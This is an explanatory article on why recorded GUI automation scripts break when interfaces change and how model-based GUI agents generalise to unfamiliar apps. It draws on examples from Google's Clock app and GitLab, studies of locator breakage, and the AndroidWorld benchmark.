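# Generalisation of GUI agents to unseen apps and changed interfaces, and why scripted automation breaks

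## Two ways for a program to operate an interface

A graphical user interface (GUI) is the set of windows, buttons, menus and text fields through which a person uses software. A program can also operate a GUI by opening apps, tapping buttons, filling in forms and reading the results. Companies use such programs to test their apps and to move data between systems that have no other connection. The older kind replays a script, a fixed sequence of interface actions that somebody wrote or recorded. The newer kind is the GUI agent, which uses a trained model to read the screen and choose an action, and repeats this until it finishes the task.

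Scripts and agents both have trouble with interfaces that differ from the ones they were developed on. Scripts break when a button moves, gets a new name or loads late. Agents tolerate many such changes, but they succeed much less often in apps and layouts that their training did not cover. Generalisation is how well an agent's skill carries over to unfamiliar software.

A program could avoid the GUI if every app offered an API, a set of commands meant for other programs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation*, that many phone apps offer none. Every app has a GUI, though, whatever its internal design.

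### What a program can see and do

An outside program can read a screen as a screenshot or as an element tree, which is a structured description of what is on the screen. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) used an emulated phone whose screenshots are 2,400 by 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, or about 7.8 million numbers. A web page's element tree is called the DOM (document object model). A phone app has an accessibility tree, which exists mainly so that tools such as screen readers can describe the app to people who cannot see it. Google's Android Developers page *AccessibilityNodeInfo* defines each node of this tree as a piece of the window's content plus the actions that a program can request from it. A button's node typically holds its text or a description, the corners of the rectangle it occupies, and flags such as "clickable".

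Pixels show everything a sighted person would see, but they don't include the names of controls or the boundaries between them. The accessibility tree has names and exact positions, but only as far as the app's developers supplied them, and it may not match the app's internal structure one to one. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, 2026) built an agent that relies heavily on the tree. They warn that the agent cannot reliably operate mobile games and other apps that lack accessibility support.

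In the setup of Rawles and colleagues, an agent can tap, double-tap, long-press, scroll, swipe, type text, press Enter, go back, go to the home screen, open an app, wait, report a status, or give an answer. The Android Debug Bridge, a developer's tool for sending commands to a phone, turns each tap into a touch at a pair of coordinates, so the agent's choice of a button always becomes a point on the screen. Waiting is included because the screen often changes some time after a tap.

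### Setting an alarm with a script

Setting an alarm for 6:00 PM on an Android phone is a small example task. The steps for a person, given in Google's *Set, cancel, or snooze alarms on your Android device*, are to open the Clock app, tap Alarm, tap Add, set the hour and minutes, tap AM or PM if the phone uses the 12-hour format, and tap OK.

To turn this into a script, somebody does it once while a recorder runs. Android Studio, Google's programming environment, includes a recorder for people who test their own apps, the Espresso Test Recorder. In the account that Android Developers give of it, the tester starts the recorder, picks a device and uses the app, while the tool captures each tap and each piece of typing. The tester can add assertions, which are checks that some element exists or shows a certain text, and then save the recording as a test. Tools for robotic process automation,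 the office version of the same idea, also record a user's actions and repeat them, often across several apps. A recording of the alarm task would look roughly like this:

1. Open the Clock app.
2. Tap the element labelled "Alarm".
3. Tap the point at the bottom centre of the screen (where the Add button is).
4. Type 6 in the hour field and 00 in the minutes field.
5. Tap the element labelled "PM".
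6. Tap the element labelled "OK".
7. Check that "6:00 PM" appears on the screen.

On replay, the program runs these lines in order. Each line after the first pairs an action or a check with a locator, the rule the script uses to find its target. Most lines here use a label, and one uses a position. Hand-written scripts have the same form. An example from Android Developers finds a text field by its identifier, types "Steve" into it, finds a button by its identifier, clicks it, and checks that a greeting to Steve appears.

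The recording fixes the goal, the order of the steps, the text and the targets. At replay, the locators only search the current screen for a match, and line 3 doesn't even do that, because it taps a fixed position. This makes a script quick and exactly repeatable, as testers want, but it cannot respond to anything its author did not foresee. On a phone set to the 24-hour format, there is no "PM" to tap, and an hour of 6 means six in the morning. In August 2025 Google began rolling out version 8.1 of its Clock app, which changed the app's large button from a circle at the bottom centre to a square in the bottom-right corner (9to5Google, *Google Clock 8.1 rolling out Material 3 Expressive redesign*, 2025). After that update, line 3 taps the button's old position, the screen for entering a time never opens, and line 4 has no hour field to type in.

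An author can write conditions into a script ("if there is no PM button, type 18"), but has to anticipate each case. *Practical Android Test Recording with Espresso Test Recorder* (Negara, Esfahani and Buse, 2019) describes tests for mobile apps as hard to write, often fragile, and burdensome to maintain, and reports that many developers therefore write few or none and test by hand. Liu and colleagues report a similar problem in office automation, where each change to an app's layout can require a professional to repair the scripts.

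Some phones and apps accept a more direct command for this task. In *From Tapping to Hopping* (2026), for example, an agent can set an alarm without tapping inside the Clock app by calling a shortcut with the hour and, optionally, the minutes and a label.

### Setting the same alarm with an agent

An agent receives the goal as a sentence, such as "Set an alarm for 6:00 PM", without the steps, and works in a loop. M3A, which Rawles and colleagues built to try out their test environment, is a fairly simple example.

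The loop begins when the program captures the screen and draws a numbered box around each element it finds in the element tree. It sends this picture to a large AI model, along with a list of the elements, the goal, the permitted actions, general advice on using a phone, and a history of earlier steps. The model writes out its reasoning and picks an action. The next step is grounding, which means matching a described target, such as "the Add button", to an exact place on the screen. M3A's model gives the number of a box, and the program looks up where that box is. Other agents produce coordinates directly from the screenshot. After the program performs the action, M3A adds a reflection step, in which the model compares the screen before and after, and summarises what it intended, whether that worked and what to do next. The program adds this summary to the history, and the loop starts again.

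In a successful run of the alarm task, the model might start at the home screen and open Clock. The app opens on the timer page, where its owner left it, so the model chooses the Alarm tab. It then identifies the plus sign as the button for adding an alarm, whether the sign is at the bottom centre or in the corner. The time picker is a dial with hands. Dragging a hand to an exact position is the kind of precise movement that Rawles and colleagues found agents bad at, so a good choice is to switch to typing. After the model enters 6 and 00, the screenshot shows AM highlighted, so it chooses PM and then OK. The list now shows 6:00 PM, and the agent reports that it has finished.

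The developers of an agent also fix much in advance: the list of actions, the format of the screen input, the model's instructions and parameters, and a limit on the number of steps. During the run, the agent determines the order of the steps, the target of each one and when to stop. Moving a button need not affect the agent, because none of its instructions contain the old position.

But each of those choices can go wrong. Favreau and colleagues report that an early single-model version of their agent failed 42 of 116 tasks. In 12 of them, the agent proceeded as if it had typed text correctly when it had not. In 9, it lost track of its progress in a task of more than ten actions, and in 5 it kept trying an action that had already failed. Agents can also be slow. M3A averaged 3.9 minutes per task, though Favreau and colleagues report 31 seconds for a later system of their own.

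### How agents acquire their skill

Most current agents start from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Training on a very large and general collection of images and text can by itself give the model some ability to operate an app. For M3A, Rawles and colleagues wrote instructions for an existing model and did not train it further.

Many developers then train the model on demonstrations, a method called supervised fine-tuning or imitation. Each step of a demonstration supplies one example. The input *x* is the instruction, the current screenshot and the history so far, and the correct output *a* is the action the demonstrator took. Training adjusts the parameters to make *a* more probable given *x*, by minimising the average of −log π(*a* | *x*) over all the examples, where π(*a* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to *a*.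 *MobileWeave* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an existing model as the teacher to carry out tasks in a simulated phone, and kept 1,332 successful runs of about 11.6 steps each, or about 15,400 examples. Successful demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model that has only imitated them gets little practice in recovering from its own. *MobileWeave* therefore added examples from the points where the trained model got stuck in a loop, with the teacher supplying the next action.

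Reinforcement learning often follows. The agent attempts tasks itself, a checker returns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. This raises the expected reward, which with these rewards equals the success rate on the training tasks. This stage needs no demonstrations, but it does need many attempts and a reliable checker.

Both methods improve behaviour on the screens and tasks in the training set. Neither formula contains a term for apps outside that set, and He and colleagues remark that the training tasks limit what such an agent learns. Skill may still carry over to other apps, because their screens resemble each other and the original vision-language model supplies general knowledge. Researchers have to measure how much carries over.

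### How a benchmark decides that a task succeeded

AndroidWorld, a test environment built by Rawles and colleagues at Google, checks the outcome of a task instead of comparing the agent's actions with a human demonstration, which would penalise an agent that reached the goal by another route. It has 116 task templates across 20 real Android apps. A template is a task with blanks, such as "send a text message to {number} with message: {message}", which the program fills at random to produce a task instance. For the text message, AndroidWorld first empties the phone's message database. When the agent has finished, it searches the database for a message with the right number and wording.

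AndroidWorld's four Clock tasks cover the stopwatch and the timer, but the same method works for alarms. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Mobile Device Control Agents across Diverse Configurations* (2024), checks some tasks by reading the hour and minutes from the Clock app's alarm database. An alarm for 6:00 PM should appear there as hour 18, minute 0. If an agent typed the right digits but left AM selected, the database would store hour 6 and the agent would fail the task.

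Success rates on AndroidWorld have risen quickly. In the first experiments, the best result was 30.6%, from M3A using GPT-4 Turbo with only the element tree as input. Two software engineers tried the tasks and completed 80%, failing mostly because they misread instructions or made small slips. In February 2026 Favreau and colleagues reported 100%, using several cooperating agents with narrow roles and a routine that checks typed text against what the phone contains. In a November 2026 revision, they ran an improved version three times on every task. It averaged 98.0%, solving every task at least once and 94% of them all three times. Five other systems also had reported scores of 100% by then, each from a single run.

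We can be fairly confident, then, that current agents can do these 116 kinds of task in these 20 apps, but that does not by itself show how they would do in another app. AndroidWorld keeps the interface constant so that results are comparable. It uses one emulated phone model, one version of Android and one fixed version of each app, and it resets the clock to the same afternoon in October 2023 before every task. The random filling changes the phone number and the wording of the message, but not the position of the Send button. Developers can also study the benchmark closely. Favreau and colleagues went through 27 rounds of changes using AndroidWorld's tasks, and although they kept the final test instances separate, those instances came from the same templates and apps. They say that results may differ in apps with unfamiliar designs.

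Favreau and colleagues also tested their system on 62 short web tasks that they had not used in development. People complete all of these tasks. The system completed 70.2% before its last improvements, which added about 8 points. The tasks differ in kind from AndroidWorld's, so the shortfall is not a clean measure of unfamiliarity, but it suggests that a near-perfect score on one benchmark does not reliably predict the score on another. The conference version of *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2025) tested M3A on a different phone with an older version of Android. M3A scored 28.4%, against an average of 29.0% on the usual phone. This suggests that small differences in layout do little harm, though a modest loss would be hard to detect with a success rate this low.

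### The changes that matter

Real software changes, and the redesign of Google's Clock app made several kinds of change at once. It changed the appearance by giving active alarms a fully coloured background, and the layout by moving the large button to the corner. It also changed the workflow, which is the order of screens and actions by which the user reaches a goal. Tapping an alarm now slides up a sheet for editing it, whereas the old version opened the settings in place. Android Authority's *Sound the alarm* (2025) reported a new screen for setting up alarms as well.

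A new app, such as the clock that another phone maker installs, is a larger change, because the same goal may need different controls in a different order. Whether an app is new to an agent depends on what its training included, which outsiders often cannot find out. Finally, an interface can change while the program is running. A notification may cover the OK button just before the tap, or the time picker may open a second later than it did during the recording.

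## Locators: why a recorded script loses its target

The alarm script could no longer find the Add button after Google moved it, because the script located the button by position. Locating it by label would still have worked after the move, but not after a change to the label's wording. A locator identifies its target by some property, and it works as long as the target keeps that property and no other element on the screen shares it.

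### What each kind of locator depends on

The oldest locators are screen coordinates. *Visual GUI testing in practice* (Garousi, Afzal and colleagues, 2020) describes tools that click at fixed points as the first generation of automated GUI testing, and says that testers now rarely use them. A coordinate still works if an element's name, label, colour or place in the code changes, but it misses the element if a redesign, a smaller screen, a dragged window or a new banner moves it.

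An identifier is a name that a developer gives to an element in the program's code, and users normally never see it. It can stay the same when the element is moved, recoloured or translated, but a script that relies on it breaks if a developer renames it, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the interface. Hammoudi (2016), in *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, gives an example from PHPFusion, a program for managing websites. Between versions 7.00.06 and 7.00.07, the identifier of a text field changed from "user_name" to "AdminUsername", and a test could no longer find the field. Even changing a small letter to a capital can break a test in this way. Some programs generate identifiers automatically, for instance by increasing a number each time a user submits a form, and these soon go out of date in a recorded script.

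A locator that uses visible text, such as "OK" or "Alarm", still works when the element moves or changes colour, or when the code behind it changes. It breaks when somebody rewords the label or the user switches languages. It is also unreliable when the label contains data, such as an unread message count, or when two elements on screen have the same label.

A path gives an element's place in the element tree. One of Hammoudi's examples, `//html/body/form/div/input[5]`, matches the fifth input element inside a container (a "div"), inside a form, inside the body of the page. The target's label, colour and identifier can all change without affecting this path. But the path depends on everything between the top of the tree and the target. If a developer wraps the form in one more container, which no user would notice, the path matches nothing. If the developer deletes an input above the target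 in the same container, the target becomes the fourth input, and the path matches the input after it or, if there isn't one, nothing.

The last kind of locator is an image. The script's author stores a small picture of the button, and the tool searches the screen for a region that looks like it. This works on any software, including programs without a usable element tree, and a code change can break it only if the change is visible. However, Dwarakanath, Era and colleagues (2018) point out in *Accelerating Test Automation through a Domain Specific Language* that a new browser resolution or background colour can be enough to break such a script.

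### One control in three versions of GitLab

GitLab is a web application in which programmers store their code and a history of every saved change, or "commit". In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) upgraded one GitLab installation by GitLab's official procedure and compared the same project page in three versions. The project's data stayed the same, and so did the purpose of the control they looked at, which opens the list of commits.

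In version 15.7, this control is a link in the project's summary with the text "48 Commits" and the classes "nav-link" and "stat-link" (classes are names that web developers attach to elements, mostly to style them). In version 16.11, it is a dedicated button with the text "History", the class "btn" and no identifier meant for tests. In version 18.9, the button still has the text "History", but it is in a different position and has a test identifier, "last-commit-history".

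A careful author working with version 15.7 might write the following locator in XPath, a language for describing places in an element tree:

`//a[contains(@class, "stat-link") and contains(., "Commits")]`

This matches a link whose class includes "stat-link" and whose text includes "Commits". The author has left out the number 48, which would go out of date with the next commit, and has avoided a long path. Even so, the locator does not match the History button in either later version, because the button has neither the class nor the word. The simpler locators fare no better:

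| Kind of locator | What a script for version 15.7 could use | What the script would need later |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | The centre of the link in the project summary | A different point in 16.11, and another in 18.9 |
| Identifier | "commit-icon", on the small icon inside the link | Nothing available in 16.11; "last-commit-history" in 18.9 |
| Visible text | "48 Commits" | "History" |
| Path | The route to a link in the project summary | The route to a button in a toolbar |
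| Image | A picture of the icon and the number | A picture of the History button |

An old locator might still match something else on the page. For example, GitLab 16.11 moved project information and links into a sidebar. If a commit count with the old class is still on the page, the script would click it and might arrive at the right list.

Anyone repairing the script for version 16.11 would again have to choose a property to identify the link. The text "History" would still work in 18.9, coordinates would fail, and the class "btn" could match any link that looks like a button. The 16.11 page doesn't show which of these properties the next version will keep.

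### What happens when a script meets the change

In the simplest case, the locator matches nothing and the script stops with an error, as in the PHPFusion example. The script does no damage, and whoever repairs it knows where to start.

A locator that matches the wrong element causes a worse problem, because the script keeps running. Ricca, Leotta and colleagues (2013), in *Web Testware Evolution*, note that after a change to a website, locators "may fail or may behave incorrectly". Hammoudi illustrates this with a form for registering a car on a university campus. Her script selects the option "Male" by locating the third element of the form. If a developer removes the name field from the top, the third element becomes "Female". The script selects it and continues, and the mistake is revealed only three steps later, when an expected warning about the empty name field does not appear. A script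 without that check would submit the wrong data.

Coordinates are especially prone to this because there is nearly always something at any given point. Other locators can have the same problem. *Who's to Blame?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that when several elements match, Selenium, a widely used browser automation tool, takes the first one in the page's code, even if it is invisible.

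A script can also fail even though it finds every target, because the workflow has changed. The new version may require a checkbox that used to be optional, or reject a password that it used to accept. A workflow change is easy to mistake for a lost target. Suppose a developer adds a confirmation page after the Submit button. The script clicks Submit correctly but then cannot find its next element, which is now one page further on, and the error message reports a missing element. Hammoudi calls the failed search the proximal cause of the breakage and the added page its distal cause. She classifies breakages by proximal cause, so her figures would count this one as a failed search.

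### Fragility and flakiness

Coppola, Morisio and Torchiano (2017), in *Scripted GUI Testing of Android Apps*, call a GUI test fragile if it needs modification as the app evolves because of a change in the interface and not in what the app does. The GitLab script is fragile in this sense, because both versions let users see the list of commits.

A flaky test, by contrast, passes on one run and fails on another although neither the test nor the app has changed, often because something loaded more slowly than usual. Rerunning the test usually distinguishes flakiness from a broken locator, because a flaky test eventually passes, while a test with a broken locator keeps failing until somebody edits the locator.

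Testers also distinguish a broken test from a failed one. *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* (2021) explains that a failed test exposes a real fault in the application, as the test is meant to. A broken test no longer applies to the application, so it gives no information about faults. Somebody still has to inspect the test to find out which has happened.

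### How often scripts break

Coppola and colleagues estimated fragility from the edits that developers made to their tests. They searched 18,930 open-source Android projects from GitHub for six testing tools and found that about 8.5% used at least one. A program then compared the test files of each release with those of the release before. The researchers counted changed lines inside an existing test as a sign of fragility. If a developer had only added or removed tests, they attributed the change to new functions in the app. On average, 8.2% of test classes (files that each hold a group of related tests) showed signs of fragility from one release to the next, and 20.2% did so at least once in their lifetime.

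This measure can both overcount and undercount. The researchers inspected 30 of the flagged classes by hand and found that a change in the GUI explained the edit in 21 of them. If that proportion holds generally, the 8.2% falls to about 6%. The measure also misses broken tests that nobody repaired. Of the 423 projects that used Espresso, Google's testing tool, only 181 had ever modified a test class, and the researchers suspect that tests in many of the others fell out of use. In an earlier trial, Coppola and two colleagues wrote a small set of tests for the K-9 Mail app and adapted it to different releases themselves. Up to 75% of the tests needed changes because of the GUI.

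Studies that run old scripts on new versions also find high rates of breakage. Garousi and colleagues tried two tools that locate elements by image, Sikuli and JAutomate, at a large Turkish software company that works in defence. On the next version of the software, 59.1% of the Sikuli test scripts and 47.8% of the JAutomate ones broke for reasons other than faults in the software.

Zhang and colleagues tested scripts on live commercial websites. They took the recorded steps from Mind2Web, a mid-2023 collection of tasks that people had carried out on popular websites, and turned them into Selenium scripts. The scripts used identifiers where elements had them and positions in the tree only as a last resort. The researchers kept the longest script for each of 120 websites. In late 2024, all 120 scripts failed. The researchers repaired each one until it passed at least twice, then ran them all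 again about six months later, and 98 (81.7%) failed.

Small interface changes, often side effects of unrelated development work, accounted for 50 of these 98 failures. Poorly chosen locators accounted for another 24, and workflows that no longer matched the script for 12. Some of the small changes altered or removed identifiers, including test identifiers like the one in GitLab 18.9. Developers add test identifiers specifically to give automated tools something stable to refer to. Long scripts on busy shopping and travel sites are a hard case, though, and scripts for an office system that changes once a year should last longer.

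Longer scripts are more likely to break because one lost step is enough to stop them. If each step independently has a 95% chance of surviving an update, a script of *n* steps survives with probability 0.95^*n*, which is about 90% for two steps, 77% for five and 36% for twenty. In practice the steps are not independent, since removing one window can break many of them at once.

Molnar (2017), in *An Initial Study on Ideal GUI Test Case Replayability*, found the same tendency over a longer period. He wanted to know how many scripts would remain usable if a program could always recognise the same element in a new version. He took 13 versions of FreeMind, a program for drawing mind maps, and 17 versions of jEdit, a text editor, covering about seven and ten years. He matched the elements of successive versions with a program and checked every match by hand. Then he generated nearly a million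 short scripts of two to five steps and sorted them, for each later version, into four groups:

- scripts that work unchanged, because the identifiers of all their targets are the same
- scripts that work once a program has updated the identifiers
- scripts whose targets all still exist, but which can no longer reach them in the original order
- scripts with at least one target that no longer exists

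Almost none of FreeMind's scripts worked unchanged, even from one version to the next. The testing framework computes its identifiers from an element's properties, so small changes are enough to alter them. Most scripts still worked or could be repaired in the next version, as could about half of FreeMind's after seven years. But a single update to jEdit made about 60% of its scripts unrepairable, because the number of windows in Molnar's model fell from 16 to 12. Molnar simulated the scripts on models of each interface instead of running them, so some may be misclassified. His results still suggest that what better locators could achieve is limited by how much of the old interface the developers keep.

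Hammoudi's study is the most detailed on causes. She also published it in shorter form with Gregg Rothermel and Paolo Tonella. She recorded tests for eight web applications with Selenium IDE, a recorder that works in the browser, and ran them on successive versions, 453 in all. Whenever a test broke, she noted the cause, repaired the test and carried on to the next version. This gave 1,065 breakages:

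| What no longer matched | Share of breakages |
|---|---|
| An attribute of the target, such as its identifier, name or link address | 44.5% |
| The target's visible text | 5.9% |
| The path to the target | 12.3% |
| The target's number among similar elements | 10.9% |
| Values that the script types, selects or checks | 15.2% |
| Pop-up boxes that appeared or disappeared | 5.0% |
| Page reloads | 3.6% |
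| The time before the site logs an inactive user out | 2.6% |

The top four rows concern locators and add up to 73.6%. This often-quoted figure is a share of breakages, not of tests, and does not measure how likely a test is to break. Hammoudi counted every separate cause, so one locator that combined a name, a path and a number could contribute three breakages. She also classified breakages by proximal cause, so a page inserted into the workflow counts as a locator problem. The large share for attributes may only reflect which locators the recorder used most, and does not necessarily mean that attributes are worse locators than paths.

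Locators still break in tests written with newer web-testing tools such as Cypress and Playwright. Santos de Moura and Mehboob (2026), in *ReproBreak*, searched 359 open-source projects for edits to locators in Cypress and Playwright tests. In the four projects with the most such edits, they reproduced 449 cases in which the old locator could no longer find its target. Because they chose these projects for their many edits, the count does not show how often locators break in general.

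### Page objects and sturdier locators

According to De Luca (2024), researchers have tried to make scripts more robust, to repair them after they break, and to design web pages that are easier to automate. Practising testers mostly start with the simpler step of organising their scripts so that repairs take less time.

Dwarakanath and colleagues point out that a change to one identifier may force a tester to update many recorded scripts, and that changing a single step may mean recording the whole scenario again. The usual remedy is the page object, a piece of code that represents one page of the application and holds all its locators. Scripts then refer to "the history button", and only the page object contains the XPath expression. This reduces repair work but does not prevent breakages. If forty scripts open the commit history, an upgrade to GitLab 16.11 requires one edit instead of forty,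 but all forty scripts still fail until someone makes it.

Sturdier locators are meant to keep scripts from losing their targets. *ROBULA+* (Leotta, Stocco and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that generates XPath locators designed to survive changes to the page. A short expression with one well-chosen attribute depends on much less of the page than a full path does. *Using Multi-Locators to Increase the Robustness of Web Test Cases* (Leotta, Stocco and colleagues, 2015) uses several locators for the same element, so a script can still find it if one locator fails. Both approaches work best when an update changes one or two of an element's properties, and are less useful when all of them change at once, as in the move from GitLab 15.7 to 16.11.

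Application developers can also help by giving every control a test identifier, which Zhang and colleagues recommend making a mandatory coding standard. A company can adopt this rule when it tests its own software, but not when it automates somebody else's website. Developers also sometimes change these identifiers, as the repeat run showed.

Matching by image doesn't depend on the code, which makes it attractive for software that offers no element tree and for checking what a user would see. It doesn't seem to reduce maintenance, though. About half of the scripts in Garousi's study broke with the next version, and the tools sometimes failed to recognise images that were there. Dwarakanath and colleagues add that such scripts take longer to write, because choosing a value from a drop-down list, for example, requires one picture for the list and another for the value.

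### Self-healing by similarity

Some tools try to find a lost target again while the script is running, a feature known as self-healing. Nass (2022), in *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation*, describes a method of this kind called Similo. Instead of one property, the script stores many properties of the target. At replay, Similo compares each element *c* on the page with the stored description and computes a score:

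S(*c*) = w₁s₁(*c*) + w₂s₂(*c*) + … + wₖsₖ(*c*)

Here sᵢ(*c*) measures how closely element *c* matches the stored value of property *i*, for instance from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match, and wᵢ is the weight given to that property. The element with the highest score becomes the target.

The GitLab control can illustrate this with invented weights. Suppose the script stores the old link's destination and text, with a weight of 2 each, and its class and element type, with a weight of 1 each. Suppose also that the History button in 16.11 leads to the same address as the old link, which is plausible since both open the same list. The button then scores 3 out of 6, with 2 for the destination and 1 for being a link. If the page also contains a link to the project's branches that still has the old class, that link scores 2 out of 6, with 1 for the class and 1 for being a link. The method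 picks the History button, although its text, class and position have all changed. An exact match on the class would have picked the branches link.

Nass reports that Similo was significantly better at finding elements than a baseline method and took three milliseconds per element on average. So it is fast enough to use at every step, and it can handle changes that make any single locator fail.

But the element with the highest score may still be the wrong one. If GitLab had changed the address as well, the History button would have scored only 1, and the script would have clicked the link to the branches and carried on. Self-healing can therefore turn a visible error into a silent one. A tool could set a minimum score and stop when no element reaches it. However, a high minimum stops the script at changes it could have coped with, and a low one lets it click more wrong elements. The right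 button scored 3 out of 6, so there may be no good minimum. A wrong click may only waste time in a test, but it could be costly in a script that enters invoices.

Other methods repair the script after it has broken. *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts*, for example, matches element trees to recover lost locators. Zhang and colleagues note that some repair tools need access to the old version of the application, which testers of live websites usually lack.

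### Why a changed workflow is harder to repair

Sturdier locators, image matching and similarity scores all replace one of a script's locators with a better one, but keep the same actions in the same order. This is enough in the GitLab example, where opening the history takes one click both before and after the upgrade.

If a new version puts a confirmation page between steps 4 and 5, the target of step 5 is not on the screen when the script looks for it. No locator can find it, and one that uses a similarity score may well pick the wrong element. If a new version requires the user to tick a box that the recording never touched, all the locators find their targets but the application still rejects the form. If the developers have removed a function, the script's target no longer exists. Two of Molnar's four groups contain scripts of these kinds, which even perfect element recognition would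 not repair.

To repair such a script, somebody has to add, remove or reorder steps. Molnar describes earlier work by Atif Memon that does this automatically for tests, but notes that the repaired script no longer performs the same steps as the original. Memon's method can produce a sequence that runs, but checking that it still does what the author wanted requires knowing the script's purpose, and a recording contains only the steps. A person who remembers the purpose, or more recently a language model given a description of the problem, can work out what to change. Most research on repair has concentrated on the easier problem of broken locators, such as identifiers, names and paths. *A Systematic Literature Review of Test Breakage Prevention and Repair Techniques* (2019), which draws on 41 studies, found that most techniques for web tests offer repairs for these.

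In the first run of Zhang's study, 99 of the 120 broken scripts had problems with the choice of locators, but most scripts had more than one problem. The steps in 30 scripts no longer matched the website's workflow, and 42 scripts contained outdated input, such as fixed dates. Even with perfect locators, at least 42 of the 120 scripts would still have failed.

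## State space: why the possible screens cannot be listed in advance

A script with an expired date or an outdated workflow could have included a branch, meaning an extra condition, to handle that case. A script with a branch for every situation would never break, but writing one would first require a list of the situations, and even a small app has far too many to list.

### States, observations, actions and transitions

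Researchers usually describe these situations with a model from reinforcement learning. A state is everything about the machine at one moment that can affect what happens next, and the state space is the set of all possible states. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate desktop computers, defines the state as the apps' databases, the files and the user interface together. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) also includes the apps' memory and the condition of the network.

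An observation is the part of the state that the program receives, usually a screenshot or an element tree. An action is one operation, such as a tap. A transition is the change from one state to the next after an action. With *s* for states, *o* for observations and *a* for actions, step *t* looks like this:

o_t = Ω(s_t)  and  s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)

Here Ω gives the screen for each state, and T describes how an action changes the state. Hu and colleagues could treat T as fully predictable because they switched off automatic updates and notifications. On an ordinary phone, network delays and background events also change the screen, so T gives a probability for each possible next state.

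The whole model is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the program receives the observation *o* but never the state *s*. Earlier observations and actions can help it infer the hidden part of the state, so an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, normally takes the history as input as well as the current screen: π(a_t | goal, o_1, a_1, …, o_t). In the same notation, a plain script is a fixed list of actions a_1, …, a_n.

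### What one screenshot leaves out

The alarm list in a clock app shows only the alarms that fit on the screen, and it doesn't show the phone's alarm volume or every permission the user has granted or refused. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) lists scroll positions, stacks of open dialogs and unfinished text edits as other things a single screenshot can miss. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Recovery* that a hidden configuration file can change while the screenshot stays identical.

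Past actions can also affect what an app does next without changing what is on the screen. For *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 800 pairs of interaction histories in real Android apps. Both histories in a pair end on exactly the same screen, but the same next action has different results. In one pair, the user moves a file in the first history and cancels the move in the second. Both histories then return to the same search box in the destination folder, where a search finds the file only if it was moved. Other pairs differ in the contents of the clipboard, the order of a music queue or the time left on a timer.

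The researchers gave these pairs to three models that predict the next screen. With only the current screen and the action as input, no model could get both halves of a pair right, because the two inputs were identical. With the raw history added, the models got both halves right in 5% to 16% of pairs. With a correct description of the hidden state, that rose to 70% to 89%. The history contained the missing facts, but these fairly small models extracted few of them. An agent can also find those facts by opening the folder.

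### Counting the forms of one screen

Suppose an app has a screen with a Save button, and that only six things about it vary:

| What varies | Options | Forms so far |
|---|---|---|
| Screen size | 4 | 4 |
| Font size | 3 | 12 |
| Theme (light or dark) | 2 | 24 |
| Language | 5 | 120 |
| App version | 3 | 360 |
| A permission (granted or refused) | 2 | 720 |

Each option can combine with all the others, so this one screen has 720 forms. A script recorded on one of them may work on very few of the rest. A coordinate locator still works when the theme changes, but if every other change moves or covers the button, it works on only 2 of the 720 forms. A locator that uses the label also works when the screen size or font size changes. If each language and version words the label differently, and a refused permission puts a dialog over the button, it works on 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 forms. If the label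 stays the same in all three versions, it works on 72.

The same screen may also depend on ten conditions that are independently on or off, such as whether the user has signed in, whether the keyboard is open, and whether the list is empty. Ten such conditions have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, which brings the total for this one screen to 720 × 1,024 = 737,280 forms. Capturing one form per second would take eight and a half days, and each further condition would double the time.

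Some of these combinations may never occur, and others may look alike. But the count leaves out the user's data. A 20-letter name can take 26^20 values, about 2 × 10^28, and a long name can push a button off the screen. Developers cannot train or test an agent on all these forms either, so they use a sample and should keep part of it out of training.

### The screen-transition graph

For many purposes, most of the 737,280 forms are the same screen. Software testers therefore represent an app with a much smaller screen-transition graph, which has a node for each screen and an arrow for each action that leads from one screen to another. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectively Modeling UI Transition Graphs for Android Apps via Reinforcement Learning*, write it as G = (U, E, Σ), where U contains the screens, E the arrows and Σ their labels. Each label consists of a control and an event,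 such as a click on the menu button. Full pages, menus and dialogs all count as screens.

A script without branches is one path through this graph. The alarm script goes from the home screen to the Clock app, then to the Alarm tab, the time picker and back to the list of alarms. If every screen had three arrows leading out, there would be 3^10 = 59,049 routes of ten steps from the starting point, and a script with two yes/no branches would follow at most four of them.

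A program can try to draw the graph by exploring the app. Guo and colleagues built RLDroid to do this. It first analyses the app's code, which takes 22 seconds on average, to find screens and likely connections between them. It then spends half an hour trying the controls systematically, guided by this draft graph. For another half hour it uses a simple form of reinforcement learning, with rewards for actions it has seldom tried and for reaching new screens.

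In 29 Android apps, RLDroid found 871 screens and 2,726 transitions, an average of 30 screens per app and about three transitions per screen. A manual check found no false transitions. The next best tool, SceneDroid, found 713 screens and 2,038 transitions in the same apps. GoalExplorer, which only analysed the code, reported 3,436 transitions, of which 2,577 were false.

RLDroid's graphs are also incomplete, though nobody has a full list of the screens to compare them with. One indication is that Monkey, a tool that generates random input, executed 31.4% of the apps' code in an hour per app on its own and 50.3% with RLDroid's graph as a guide, so about half the code still did not run. The researchers also used a single emulator set-up with Android 7.1. Of the variations counted above, they explored one screen size and one version of each app.

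The number of screens in a graph also depends on what counts as the same screen. A tool that compares only the types of control on a page may merge different pages, while one that compares whole screenshots adds a new node whenever a message arrives, so the graph grows without limit. This problem is known as state explosion. RLDroid uses both the image and the structure of the page, ignoring its text, and treats a screen as new if its similarity to every earlier screen is below 0.99.

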